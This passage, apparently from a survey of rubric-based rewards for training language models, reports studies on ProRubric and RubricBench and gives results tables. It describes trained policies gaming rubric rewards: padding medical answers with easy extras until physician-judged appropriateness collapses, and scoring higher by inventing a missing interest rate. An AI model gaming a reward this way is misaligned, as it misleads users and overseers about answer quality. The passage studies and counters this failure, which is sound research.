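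Comparing the two training judges roughly separates the effect of judge error from that of missing criteria. Judges without the rubric lowered their overall rating of the medical answers by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini, but by only 0.95 after training with GPT-OSS-120B. The better judge therefore removed more than half of the drop in medicine, and in science it reduced the drop from 1.65 points to 0.31. The remaining drop is probably due mostly to the rubrics, although GPT-OSS-120B still made some mistakes.

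### Does adding up the criteria cause the harm?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets an answer that misses the most important decision make up the lost points with easy extras. A correct decision to send someone to the emergency room may carry the same weight as a reminder to drink water, even though the reminder takes no medical judgement.

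In the experiments, Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics and scored on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on each question's own detailed criteria, the kind rewarded in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, written by physicians, about whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user. After ordinary rubric training, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained policy answered a prompt that said only "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for the case.

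The problem was visible before any training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, adding a mention of a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. The table compares it with other changes:

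| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

ProRubric, which groups the criteria without changing their wording, recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. The weighted sum is therefore part of the problem in medicine. But most of the loss remains, and ProRubric's answers are still about three times as long as the untrained model's. The group scores are still added together, so extra material still raises the total. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that rubrics leave out too much of what makes an answer bad, could account for much of the remaining loss.

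One overall rating did as well as ProRubric here and takes no preparation, which agrees with the results in *Rubrics as Rewards*. In science, however, it recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. Fine-tuning on example answers from the same medical dataset, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3. It lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions in medicine and science, but it is a sensible baseline to try before building a rubric reward.

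Grouping can also remove credit for a criterion that a response meets. If sympathy and a specific detail form one group in the condolence rubric, the callous note no longer earns anything for "She was 91", even from a lenient judge. But the stiff note loses its credit for sympathy because it lacks the detail, and both notes score 0.54. A group should contain only criteria that are worth little without each other.

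Writing was the exception to the general decline. Appropriateness rose by 16 points on writing tasks under the ordinary weighted sum, and judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained policy. The reason is unclear, but writing policies may work new material into the text instead of appending it. The condolence note is closer to these tasks than to a medical consultation, and its 80-word limit leaves little room for padding.

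### Rubrics written by models and by people

The quality of the criteria matters even before a policy starts to exploit them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 difficult pairs of answers from existing benchmarks, many with a rejected answer that is longer, better formatted or more confident. For each prompt, people wrote a rubric without seeing the two answers. The table shows how often judges picked the right answer:

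| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Across the seven judges tested this way, accuracy was 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with rubrics the judges generated themselves. Stronger judges helped surprisingly little, and more compute didn't help much either. Increasing the number of generated rubrics from four to 32 lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 85.3% when it was given eight human criteria instead of two.

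When models write rubrics, they often miss requirements that the user didn't state. For example, one user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic at an assumed rate, so an answer that makes up a 3% rate scores higher than one that asks. Zhang and colleagues examined five methods of generating rubrics, which recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria.

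The gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts, since Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that tend to mislead judges. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, policies trained with model-written rubrics did about as well as those trained with doctors' rubrics, but only when the model writing the rubrics had a reference answer. A reference may supply the unstated requirements that models miss on their own.

Human rubrics don't fix every mistake either. In one case, both answers failed an essential requirement, and the judge picked a winner by counting the other criteria each had met. So a judge can let easy criteria make up for an essential one even without being told to add them up.

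### Matching the form to the task

A scalar reward model suits general requests when a developer has to score many answers quickly. It is also the natural choice for best-of-N sampling, where the policy can't learn to exploit it, but it is riskier in long training runs.

A reasoning judge is worth the extra computation when telling good answers from bad ones takes several steps of thought, as it did for the hard math problems in *RLLM*. The developer should check a sample of the judge's individual verdicts as well as how often it picks the better answer.

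Rubrics work best when experts can say what a good answer needs, or when a model can derive the criteria from a reference answer. They also work well with verifiers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a study that used verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions, and found that the combination worked better than either alone.

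For the condolence service, a program should check the word limit and the banned word. Bereaved people could write a short rubric for the rest, including things a note should never do, such as treating the death as unimportant. A strong judge could read the whole rubric and give each note one rating. Every few hundred steps, people who haven't seen the rubric could compare new notes with those of the starting model, since in medicine such comparisons revealed a decline that the rubric scores did not show.
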